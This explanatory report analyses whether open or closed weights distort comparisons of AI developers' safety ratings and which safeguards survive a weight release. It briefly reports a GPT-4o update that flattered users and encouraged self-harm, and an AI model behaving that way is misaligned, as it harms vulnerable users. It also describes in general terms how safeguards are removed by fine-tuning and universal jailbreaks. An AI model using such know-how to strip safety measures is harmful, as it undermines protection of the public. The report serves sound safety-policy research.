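# Open and closed weights as a confounder in comparisons of AI developers' safety

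## What are open and closed weights, and why might they distort a safety comparison?

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts each number many times until the model predicts its training text well, and the finished list contains what the model has learned. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes weights as the parameters that determine how a model prioritises different parts of its input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and also alter it.

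An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the list for download. The developer of a closed model keeps the list on its own or a partner's servers and lets people use the model only through an app or an API (a channel through which one program sends requests to another). ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT as the standard closed examples. People often call open-weight models "open source", but the two differ. Someone with only the weights can use and modify a model but would also need the training data and code to rebuild it, and many developers don't release those.

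A closed model runs on the developer's computers, and users receive only its answers. An open model runs wherever its user likes, and the user can train it further on new examples ("fine-tuning"), including examples that make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. The equipment needed to run an open model can be modest. Meta says that two high-end Apple desktop computers can run its Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion weights. A compressed version of a much smaller Alibaba model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, fits on a single graphics card, according to IT之家's *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 模型*.

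A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot later change or withdraw the copies other people have downloaded. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer that both publishes its weights and sells API access, announced that from 14 September 2026 every API request for its V4-Pro model would go to the newer V4.1-Flash instead. The switch did not affect copies of V4-Pro that other people had already downloaded, because DeepSeek has no means of reaching them. DeepSeek made the change for cost and speed, but it would have been equally unable to reach those copies if V4-Pro had had a dangerous flaw.

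The divide between open and closed weights roughly lines up with published safety rankings. In its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, graded nine AI companies on a scale where 4.0 is an A. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. All three keep their strongest models closed. DeepSeek (0.47) and the French company Mistral (0.33), both known for publishing weights, came last. The pattern is weaker in the middle, where xAI, which sells closed models, scored 0.65 and Z.ai, which publishes its weights, scored 0.88.

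### Release mode and business model

A company's release mode does not follow neatly from how it makes its money. Companies do not divide cleanly into those that must keep their AI closed because they sell it and those that can give it away because they sell something else.

Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. On 12 October 2026 it launched its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and kept the weights of both closed. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the first is available through Meta's API and its coding product, and the second only to subscribers of the coding product. Three days after that launch, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Advertising paid for both launches, so the business model cannot by itself explain why Meta released the weights in only one of them.

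Mistral sells services to companies and governments, many of which want to run AI on their own premises, so open weights are part of its product. Its announcement of open weights for its flagship, Mistral Large 4, is in large part a sales pitch to these buyers. In it, Mistral stresses that they can host and control the model themselves.

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, sells computing through its cloud arm, and a closed model brings customers there. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that developers reach Alibaba's newest flagship model through the QwenCloud API, at $1.50 per million input tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). But Alibaba also gives away smaller models, and DeepSeek charges for API access to a model that anyone may download for free under the permissive MIT licence, as its download page shows.

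An open release also separates serving the model from making it. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) lists seven outside platforms, including Groq and Together AI, through which customers can use Muse Spark Open. The platform is then responsible for any filter on those requests. With a closed model, the developer usually runs both the model and the filters, or contracts a partner to do so.

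### Who opened what by late 2026

Accounts of which developers are "open" and which are "closed" go out of date within months. CFG's mid-2025 report describes Meta as the American developer with a consistent, ideological preference for open release, and Alibaba as mainly an open-weight developer. Meta departed from that preference with Muse Spark in April 2026. In August, Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* still listed Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max among the leading open models, and described the top models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as closed. By November, Alibaba's next flagship was closed. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reported that the company had promised smaller versions, and on 4 December it published the weights of one. Mistral moved in the opposite direction in October. It offered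 Large 4 as a preview early in the month, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported the release of the weights on 29 October.

For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the table lists the flagship models that Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* compared with Meta's launch in mid-October.

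| Developer | Flagship | Flagship's release mode | Other models with open weights | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | None | October 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Closed | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b (2025) | October 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | Gemma series, including Gemma 4 31B | October 2026 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder, Muse Wonder Full | Closed | Muse Spark Open, Muse Glimmer | October 2026 |
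| xAI | Grok 4 series | Closed | Grok-1 and Grok 2.5, both former flagships | 2025 |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | Closed | Qwen4-35B-A3B and many earlier Qwen models | December 2026 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (a larger V4.1-Pro is planned) | Open | V4 models | October 2026 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Open | Earlier GLM models | October 2026 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4 | Open | Mistral Small series | October 2026 |

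The entry for xAI is the least certain because it is based on the company's practice up to 2025 of selling its current Grok model and publishing the weights of earlier ones.

Six of the nine flagships are closed, but only Anthropic has no open model. Classifying each company as open or closed therefore discards most of the useful variation, which is within companies that release both kinds. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its July grades on 3 June 2026, after Meta had closed its strongest model but before Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max. Testing whether release mode explains a grade requires each company's release mode on that date, which in some cases differs from the table above.

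### Safety brands and safety ratings

A safety-branded developer is one that says publicly that safety is a reason it exists. Anthropic is the clearest case, since former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021 and it calls itself an AI safety company. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit promising that advanced AI would benefit all of humanity, and Google DeepMind's founders talked about the dangers of such systems long before most of the industry did. People dispute whether either still belongs in the category, given OpenAI's commercial growth and DeepMind's place inside Google. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and stance on legislation. The reviewers also counted Anthropic among four companies that had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development.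 The label is therefore used here only for what a developer says about itself. If "safety-branded" meant "does well on safety", the finding that such developers score well would be true by definition.

Four rating schemes supply the scores under discussion:

- The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, rests on 37 indicators in six domains, which a panel of seven outside experts turns into grades.
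- SaferAI, a non-profit, rates only companies' safety frameworks, meaning their published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do on finding them.
- AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, assesses what leading developers do to avert catastrophic risks; he last updated it in September 2025.
- The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a Stanford research centre, measures how much developers disclose about their models, which is a different thing from how safe the models are.

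The four assessments are not independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its domain on safety frameworks, and AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research for another domain, although its own panel did the grading. Three of the four assessments rank Anthropic first, but this is weaker evidence than the same result from three separate investigations would be.

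### Confounders and mediators

Suppose a city finds that people who cycle to work have fewer heart attacks than people who drive. The cyclists are also younger on average, and younger people are more likely to cycle and less likely to have heart attacks. Age is a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so creates or distorts a link between them. Comparing cyclists and drivers of the same age corrects for this. But cycling also lowers blood pressure, which protects the heart. Blood pressure is a mediator, a step through which the cause produces its effect. A researcher who compared only cyclists and drivers with the same blood pressure would miss part of the benefit of cycling.

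Release mode could act as a mediator or a confounder. If a developer keeps its weights closed because it fears what people would do with them, closing them is one way its concern for safety takes effect. Release mode is then a mediator, and a comparison restricted to closed models will understate what that concern achieves. But a developer might close its weights because it makes its money by selling access, and the same income might pay for the safety staff, outside testing and long reports that raters look for. In that case, some of its score would have come without any special concern for safety. Strictly, the confounder is the income, and calling release mode the confounder is shorthand, since closed weights are a visible sign of that income.

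The statistical treatment therefore depends on why the developer closed its weights, which a table of scores doesn't show. A company may well have both motives.

### Three readings of "they score better because they are closed"

On the protection reading, closed weights allow real protections. The developer sees the requests, can refuse or filter them, can ban an account and can withdraw a model, as DeepSeek did for its API customers in September. By contrast, CFG writes that open-weight models "come with no undo button". If this reading is right, the gap in scores reflects a gap in risk, and adjusting the scores for release mode would remove a real difference. The size of the gap in risk is debatable. The same CFG report notes that techniques for getting round safeguards are keeping pace with the safeguards of the newest models, including closed ones. Developers of open models can also build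 some protection into the weights, and Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because outsiders would be able to modify it.

The scoring reading is that the ratings reward closed weights in themselves. Suppose a scheme has ten equal items, three of which only a developer running its own service can pass. A closed developer that passes every item scores ten, and an open developer that behaves identically in every other respect scores seven. Whether that is unfair depends on the three items. An item on how well a developer polices accounts on its service may track a real danger, or it may penalise an open developer for lacking a tool that would not make its model safer. The choice between this reading and the protection reading therefore has to be made separately for each criterion. A scheme that gives points for openness can be biased the other way.

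Closed weights may simply go along with something else that raises scores, such as a company's income, country, staff size or willingness to fill in forms. In the AI Safety Index, five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai), and the four that did not had the lowest scores. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers feed into others, so part of the gap may reflect willingness to fill in forms. The institute concedes that, because it works mainly from public information, it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Not answering may also be a symptom of poor practice, and answering cannot add much to a score on its own, because Alibaba, which did not answer, scored only 0.01 below Z.ai, which did.

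All three explanations can be partly true, but they predict different things. If protections or scoring rules cause the gap, it should shrink among developers, or models, that share a release mode. If income or disclosure causes it, closed developers should still differ widely from one another. Distinguishing the protection explanation from the scoring explanation requires evidence from outside the ratings on how much misuse and harm follows from each kind of release.

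## Which safeguards does a developer lose by releasing weights, and which can it keep?

When a developer releases a model's weights, every downloaded copy includes the model-level safeguards, such as a trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, because they are part of the weights. Downloaded copies don't include deployment-side safeguards, which run outside the model on the developer's own computers.

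### What each safeguard needs in order to work

Input and output classifiers are programs, often small AI models, that read each request or answer and block the dangerous ones. A developer can enforce them only if every request passes through a computer it controls. A developer that releases a model's weights can publish a classifier with them, but it can no longer enforce the classifier, because anyone who holds the weights can run the model without it.

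Monitoring and bans depend on accounts. Requests to an API arrive under a customer's key, so the developer can detect a pattern of abuse and close the account. A downloaded copy has no account and sends nothing back, so the developer loses both safeguards entirely and stops learning how people misuse its model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the open-weight developer Z.ai, suggests studying abuse on comparable API services and sharing warnings across the industry, but concedes that these measures only partly make up for the loss.

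A developer also can't enforce rate limits on downloaded copies of its model. It enforces them by counting each customer's requests on its server, but only hardware limits a person running their own copy. According to Tse and colleagues, the substantial computing power and expertise needed to run and retrain the largest models are still a barrier. Meta's claim that two high-end desktop computers can run Muse Spark Open suggests that the cost of running them, at least, is falling.

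Releasing weights weakens identity checks but doesn't eliminate them. The developer of a closed model can check who customers are before granting access. After an open release, the developer no longer controls access, but websites that distribute the weights and platforms that run the model for paying customers can still check identities. These checks miss anyone who gets the weights another way, such as from someone who passed a check and shared a copy.

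A developer that releases a model's weights loses rollback, the ability to return every user to an earlier version when a new one is faulty. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a review of safeguards for open models. A developer can still publish a corrected version of an open model, but it helps only where the people running the model install it. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, adds in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*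 (August 2025) that a developer can stop offering the faulty weights, which slows their spread, and release a safer replacement to reduce demand for the old one.

The loss of rollback also benefits users in one way. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) counts it as a benefit that developers can't change or withdraw an open model on which someone has built a product.

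Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an API. The training runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can inspect the examples, test the result and withdraw it. A developer can't supervise the fine-tuning of a downloaded model in this way, and people can cheaply remove the refusals trained into it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), a proposal for matching access to capability, argues that a provider can detect and revoke harmful fine-tuning on its own API but can do neither once the weights are out. Detection on an API can still fail. As the paper also notes, researchers have removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning API, and Casper and colleagues list the reliable detection of disguised harmful training data as an open problem. Supervision is useful because it gives the closed developer a chance to catch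 such cases, but it doesn't guarantee that the developer will.

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output that lets a detector recognise the text or image as AI-made. Many schemes add the pattern with software that runs alongside the model, which anyone with a downloaded copy can leave out. Developers can instead train the pattern into the weights, but Casper and colleagues cite tests in which common modifications, including compression and further training, made such marks undetectable. Open release therefore weakens watermarking, though watermarks still have some value for researchers tracking how AI-made content spreads.

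Weight security means protecting the weight files from theft by hackers or employees. A closed model's other deployment-side safeguards depend on it, because anyone who steals the weights can do what someone who downloaded an open model can. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer needs to protect them from theft. It still needs to protect weights it hasn't published, including those of models it is testing before an open release.

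A developer that plans to release weights can still use staged access, opening the model to successively larger groups. Until it releases the weights at the final stage, it keeps all of the controls above.

### The developer's own app and API

A developer that releases a model's weights can still apply deployment-side safeguards when it serves the model itself. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all run their own services, where they can use the same filters, logs, identity checks and bans as a closed developer. DeepSeek also controls which model its API customers get, and has switched them from V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash. It has published safety scores with and without the filters on its service.

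After releasing a model's weights, a developer can still apply safeguards to some copies of the model, but not to all of them. The UK AI Security Institute writes in its July 2026 analysis that monitoring, classifiers and bans "cannot be universally applied" after the weights become public. Toh and Jain likewise say that once someone has a copy of the weights, the developer loses its controls "with respect to that copy".

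After a developer releases weights, the protection its own service provides depends on the kind of harm. Someone in distress who uses the developer's chatbot app will probably never download any weights, so good filters protect that person just as well as if the weights were private. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack has good reason to look for a copy without filters, and may not need much skill to get one. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the altered version for ordinary users to download.

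Meta can ask the outside platforms that run Muse Spark Open to apply its standards, and in principle could require this by contract, but it does not operate their filters.

A closed developer can use the full set of safeguards, but may use them badly. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak (a method of getting past safeguards that works across many requests) for every system it tested. It also reports that resistance to such methods varied widely between systems, usually because companies had put different amounts of effort and money into their defences.

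### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

A developer that releases weights has little control over the model afterwards, so the work it does before release matters more. The safeguard with the best experimental support is filtering, which means removing dangerous material from the model's training text. Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge that stays in its weights, whereas a filtered model never acquires that knowledge, so there should be less for anyone to recover.

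O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one model on ordinary data and the others on filtered data. Each model saw 550 billion tokens in total, so that differences between them would come from the filtering. The team worked at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

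The filter had two stages. A keyword search passed every document with fewer than two suspicious terms, which covered more than 90% of the text. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then review the remaining documents and return those it judged harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. In the main phase of training, both kinds of filtered model used the keyword search alone, which removed about 8% of the documents. In a shorter final phase, only one kind used the classifier.

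Testing for knowledge of real biological weapons would have been dangerous, so the researchers used a public set of harmless questions on related biology. They dropped questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. The filtered models did about as well as chance on a version of the test in which models could not compare the options side by side. The researchers saw no loss in performance on general knowledge and reasoning tests.

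The researchers then tried to teach the missing biology back to the models, which is the important test for open weights. They used up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, while safeguards that developers add after training had failed more than ten times sooner. Harmless further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly weakened one of the leading add-on methods but did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology test. Companies routinely fine-tune open models for ordinary purposes, so they may damage a safeguard without meaning to.

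The same experiments exposed several limits:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in the request or that a search tool retrieves. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in front of the filtered models, they answered well. Adding one of the post-training methods helped, but none of the defences survived when the researchers combined supplied information with further training. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the passage could also read it without the model, so the extra help may be small.
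- In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not a great deal of training, and someone able to run a hundred steps could run many more at little extra cost. The researchers think good training data would be the real obstacle. Building the harmless question set and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000.
- Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge and not for general tendencies. Other teams filtered out toxic and harmful text, and their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness from many sources, whereas technical facts appear in only a small part of the data.
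- The models were small and much weaker than the best models of their size, and the researchers tested only one subject, with multiple-choice questions. Whether the result holds for a model a hundred times larger is unknown.

They also taught models deliberately false biology, expecting this to strengthen the effect. It gave no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the biology test, perhaps because the models learned enough about the style of the subject to guess better.

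Later evidence is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite other work where filtering greatly reduced knowledge related to biological risk, but also a test by OpenAI's researchers where one form of filtering had little effect on gpt-oss. They can't say why, because developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how. Filtering out a whole scientific field appears to last better than filtering out a narrow topic. Cybersecurity is a harder case, since breaking into a system takes much the same knowledge as defending it.

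Closed developers can filter training data too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could then give trusted users, such as vetted biologists, access to a database of the missing material. An open developer can publish the filtered model but can't restrict which users connect it to which sources.

### Making a finished model harder to alter

Tamper resistance has the more ambitious aim of changing a finished model so that undoing its safeguards takes nearly as much effort as training a new one. Researchers have tried many methods, including simulating attacks during training and scrambling the internal patterns that dangerous topics produce.

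These defences have not held up well under outside testing. Their inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Casper and colleagues reviewed other teams' attempts to break the same kinds of defence and found that even the best held for only several hundred training steps. (A step uses several examples, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but Casper and colleagues consider the shortfall large.) The methods that held out longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge or its ability to write fluently.

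One reason for the discrepancy is that researchers usually test their own defences against the attacks they had in mind, while an attacker can try whatever works. A defence can pass one set of tests and fail after a small change in the attack settings. Tse and colleagues warn that weak tests can therefore make safeguards look more durable than they are, and want developers to report wider margins of uncertainty on their estimates of remaining risk for open models.

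It is also unclear how much resistance to further training would be enough. Casper and colleagues accept that sufficient further training can undo any safeguard, so the practical goal is to make removing safeguards burdensome. Even a safeguard that withstands thousands of training steps may take an attacker only minutes of computing to remove. Casper and colleagues suspect that methods applied to a finished model may never change it deeply enough, and that running them for longer or during the original training might work better.

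Researchers at Anthropic published a different approach in July 2026, which Tse and colleagues summarise. It trains selected capabilities into separate modules that the developer can leave out of the published weights. If this worked on large models, a developer could serve the full model through its API and publish a version without the dangerous modules. So far the researchers have shown it only at small scale.

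### Companion filters, licences and the timing of release

Several open-weight developers publish classifiers that others can run alongside their models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's NemoGuard. These classifiers can't stop determined misuse, but the UK AI Security Institute judges them useful against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and for companies that want ready-made protection in their own products.

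A licence, the legal terms on which a developer offers its weights, can forbid certain uses. It gives the developer a basis for legal action against a company that ignores it, but it probably has little effect on criminals. The restrictions tend to disappear even among law-abiding users, because people often upload modified versions of a model to public websites without the original conditions, as Tse and colleagues note. Methods for tracing which model a modified version came from could help with enforcement, but no one can yet run them across a whole website of models. Some developers impose almost no conditions. DeepSeek, for example, uses the MIT licence.

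A staged release lets a developer test a model while it still controls access. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing the risk that the model's skills would help attackers as well as defenders. Vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access and the API followed, and Z.ai planned to release the full weights after finishing its safety tests and preparations. A preview period is a safeguard only if the developer looks for problems during it and is willing to delay the release of the weights when it finds them.

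Casper and colleagues describe further options between closed and open weights. A developer could offer fine-tuning through an API for some months, without restricting the training data, to see what people would do with the open model. It could also release part of a model and keep the rest on its server, though the constant exchange between the two parts slows the model and an attacker might reconstruct the missing part. Finally, it could encrypt the weights so that only it can prepare the inputs. This currently works for models with tens of millions of weights, but even the small models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion.

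The last option is to keep the weights closed. Tse and colleagues want developers to suspend a release when a model crosses a defined danger line, and to set that line lower for open models than for closed ones because no control applied after the weights are released can make up for a mistake.

The benefit of delaying a weight release depends partly on other developers. In its July 2026 tests, the UK AI Security Institute found that the best open models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. If that continues, a company that withholds its weights delays the spread of such skills by only months, unless its rivals also withhold theirs.

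### What open-weight developers report doing

Any developer can use many of these measures, but developers have published little about them. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Six developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, though their descriptions ranged from a sentence or two for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 to a full section for IBM's Granite 3.3. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release, or methods for tracing copies. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing how dangerous its model became after deliberate tampering.

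*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar view of the safety tests that companies had disclosed by July 2025. Meta said it had evaluated its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but gave neither methods nor results. Alibaba published a short evaluation of requests about subjects such as fraud and pornography. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations.

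Neither review shows what companies did privately, and Casper and colleagues say that a developer's silence does not mean it took no precautions. Both reviews also predate Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3. But open weights alone don't explain the silence. A company that releases weights can still describe its data filtering and test an altered copy of its own model, and Google said as little about tampering tests for Gemma 3 as DeepSeek did for R1.

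The left column of the table applies to downloaded copies of an open model. The right column lists related steps that a developer can take whether or not it releases the weights.

| What open release rules out | What a developer of either kind can choose to do |
|---|---|
| Forcing every request through the developer's classifiers | Run classifiers on its own app and API, and publish them for others to use |
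| Seeing misuse and banning the people responsible | Monitor accounts on its own service and share warnings with other companies |
| Checking the identity of every user and limiting their requests | Check and limit its own customers, and vet the people who get early access |
| Recalling a faulty model or updating every copy | Publish a corrected version and stop distributing the faulty one |
| Supervising all further training | Filter the training data, try tamper-resistant methods and test the model after deliberate tampering |
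| Guaranteeing a watermark on all output | Watermark the output of its own service |
| Keeping the weights secret after release | Protect the weights before release, release in stages, or decide against publishing them |
| | Report which safeguards it used and how well they worked |

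## Where do the rating schemes reward or penalise open weights?

Developers could do much of the safety work that is compatible with releasing weights, but few report doing it, and raters rely mainly on published reports. A developer can therefore score badly because it released its weights, because it took few precautions, or because it didn't describe the precautions it took. The criteria of the four rating schemes show how far each explanation could account for a low score.

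### How the AI Safety Index reaches a grade

The Future of Life Institute gave its panel grading sheets with the evidence on all 37 indicators. Reviewers gave each company a letter grade for each domain, rather than marking every indicator, and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades into domain scores and the six domain scores into an overall score. It keeps individual grades confidential.

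Nobody outside the panel can therefore work out how many points a company lost for releasing its weights. If a reviewer weighted indicators equally within each domain, each of the nine in Current Harms would be 1/54 of the overall score, and each of the four in Safety Frameworks 1/24. The institute acknowledges that panellists' backgrounds shape their judgments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several panellists share its concerns. Those panellists may judge an irreversible release more harshly than other experts would.

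Most of the evidence concerns each company's flagship model. At the June 2026 evidence cut-off, three of the nine flagships had open weights: DeepSeek's V4, Z.ai's GLM-5 and Mistral's Large 3. Meta's flagship, Muse Spark, was closed, and the institute also recorded Alibaba's flagship, Qwen 3.5 Max, as closed.

### Which indicators depend on release mode

The table sorts the indicators by their definitions. An indicator depends directly on release mode if publishing the weights changes the evidence even if the developer does everything else the same. It depends partly on release mode if release mode affects what the developer can do or see, but the developer's conduct matters too.

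| Domain | Directly dependent | Partly dependent | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | | Bug bounties | Dangerous-capability tests; methods for drawing out hidden capabilities; human uplift trials; independent review of tests; external testing before release |
| Current Harms | Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning; User Privacy | Four safety benchmarks; watermarking; major incidents and response; military use | |
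| Safety Frameworks | | Risk treatment | Risk identification; risk analysis and evaluation; risk governance |
| Existential Safety | | Support for external safety research | Strategy; internal monitoring and control; technical safety research |
| Governance and Accountability | | | Company structure; three indicators on whistleblowing |
| Information Sharing | | System prompts; incident reporting | Behaviour specifications; five voluntary commitments; openness about extreme risks; policy engagement |

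Two indicators depend directly on release mode, 12 partly, and 23 not at all. Some placements are debatable. For instance, bug bounties could go in the last column, because a developer can pay people to find flaws in any model.

Every indicator in the Current Harms domain depends to some degree on release mode, so any bias against open weights should be strongest there. Yet Z.ai, whose flagship model has open weights, received its best grade in that domain.

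Independent indicators can still matter more for open models. One covers how thoroughly a company tries to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, for example by testing a version with its refusals removed. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its refusals, so this test shows what users will be able to do. The institute found no description of such methods from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral.

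### The fine-tuning and privacy indicators

"Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning" covers whether a company stops users from removing a model's safety measures through further training. The institute distinguishes fine-tuning on the company's own platform, where the company's filters stay active, from full release of the weights, which may let users disable every protection unless the developer has added tamper resistance. It recorded that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had fully released their frontier weights without tamper-resistant safeguards, and that the other six companies' frontier weights were protected.

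An open-weight developer could in theory do well on this indicator by making its model tamper-resistant. But existing methods hold up poorly in outside tests, so a developer that opens its flagship currently has little chance of scoring well. The evidence also leaves out the filtering of training data, whose effects lasted much longer in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments. A developer that filtered its data carefully could therefore look the same as one that did nothing.

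The institute treats companies' smaller open models unevenly. It notes that those from Meta, xAI and Alibaba lack tamper-resistant safeguards, but does not say the same of OpenAI's gpt-oss or Google's Gemma. Casper and colleagues found no mention of tamper-resistant training in the documentation for gpt-oss or for Gemma 3, an earlier version of the Gemma model in the index.

"Frontier" here means a company's own best model. A leading company could therefore publish the weights of a model stronger than Mistral's flagship and still have its frontier weights recorded as protected, as long as it kept the weights of its best model private.

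The "User Privacy" indicator favours open weights. It covers whether a company trains on users' data by default and whether customers can run powerful models privately. All nine companies train on at least some user data by default, though OpenAI, Google and Mistral make exceptions for certain business customers. The companies differ more clearly on private hosting, where the institute recorded "Yes" for DeepSeek and Z.ai and "No" for Anthropic. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Alibaba also got "No", with a note that they publish less powerful models.

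The institute also recorded "Yes" for Meta, apparently by mistake. The institute's own fine-tuning evidence describes the weights of Muse Spark as protected, and Meta published no version of that model until October, four months after the cut-off. The entry may be left over from an earlier edition, when Meta's flagship was an open Llama model. A reviewer who relied on the entry would have credited Meta with a form of privacy that its flagship didn't offer.

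A developer that publishes its flagship's weights therefore loses credit on one indicator and gains it on another in the same domain. The reviewers' published comments suggest that neither indicator had much influence. The institute's summary of their views on Current Harms discusses benchmarks, documented harms and military work but not the release of weights. Its recommendations to DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral don't include closing their weights or making them harder to alter.

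### Misuse that a developer can and can't see

Two of the partly dependent indicators concern incidents. One covers whether a company reports serious incidents to governments and other companies. The other, new in this edition, covers publicly reported harms involving a company's products and how the company responded.

A company that runs its own service can find misuse in its logs. OpenAI regularly reports on how it has disrupted malicious uses of its systems, and the institute lists these reports among the company's strengths. Z.ai receives no record when someone misuses a downloaded copy of GLM-5, so it cannot report that misuse. It can still earn credit for finding abuse on its own API.

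Running a popular service also adds to a company's record of harm. Reviewers criticised OpenAI over the case of Adam Raine, whose family alleges in a lawsuit that the company gradually removed safeguards before his death. They criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of others, including minors. Both cases involved the companies' own products. If a similar harm involved an app built on a downloaded model, news reports might name only the app, and the model's developer might never hear about it. An open-weight developer can therefore have fewer recorded incidents without having a safer model.

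The two effects work in opposite directions, and their relative size probably depends more on how many people use a company's service than on whether its weights are open. DeepSeek publishes its weights but also runs a service under its own name, where it can see misuse and be blamed for it.

The indicator on military use raises a related problem. A closed developer can set limits and refuse customers who reject them, but a developer can't withhold an open model from an army that has downloaded it. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its closed model and lost the contract. An open developer can still turn down contracts and publish a policy. Even a closed developer may know little about how its customers use a model. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked about the company's possible role in a strike on a school in Iran, he conceded that he did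 not know how the system had been used.

### Watermarks, benchmarks and other partial cases

On the watermarking indicator, a company's country mattered more than whether its weights were open. Open release makes watermarks easier to avoid, but the two Chinese companies with open flagships did well because a Chinese national standard has required companies to label AI-generated content since 2025. The institute recorded "Yes" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, and found no text watermark for Anthropic, Meta, xAI or Mistral. The labelling duties apply to companies that provide AI services, so a person who runs DeepSeek's model at home can leave the label out.

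Four indicators are benchmarks, standard sets of test questions that measure how a model responds to harmful requests and similar challenges. Researchers who run a benchmark through an API test the model together with any filters on that service, while those who run it on downloaded weights test the model alone. Closed weights can also prevent testing, because researchers need the developer to give them access, whereas anyone with enough computing power can test an open model. The index has no results for Meta's Muse Spark on any of the four benchmarks.

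Release mode has a smaller influence on three other indicators:

- **System prompts** are instructions that the operator of a service puts before each conversation. The institute gives credit for publishing them. An open-weight developer can publish the prompt for its own app, but other platforms write their own. Most closed developers didn't earn this credit either, since only Anthropic and xAI had published any.
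- **Bug bounties** are payments to outsiders who find flaws. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Such a bounty is less useful for an open model, because the developer can't repair downloaded copies and users can remove the refusals by fine-tuning anyway. Meta has nevertheless run a bounty programme since 2023, including the years when its main models were open.
- **Support for outside safety research** includes giving researchers access to models. Open weights provide deep access to anyone, so release should count in a developer's favour here. The three developers with open flagships still received an F for the whole Existential Safety domain, so any credit for access did not raise their grades far.

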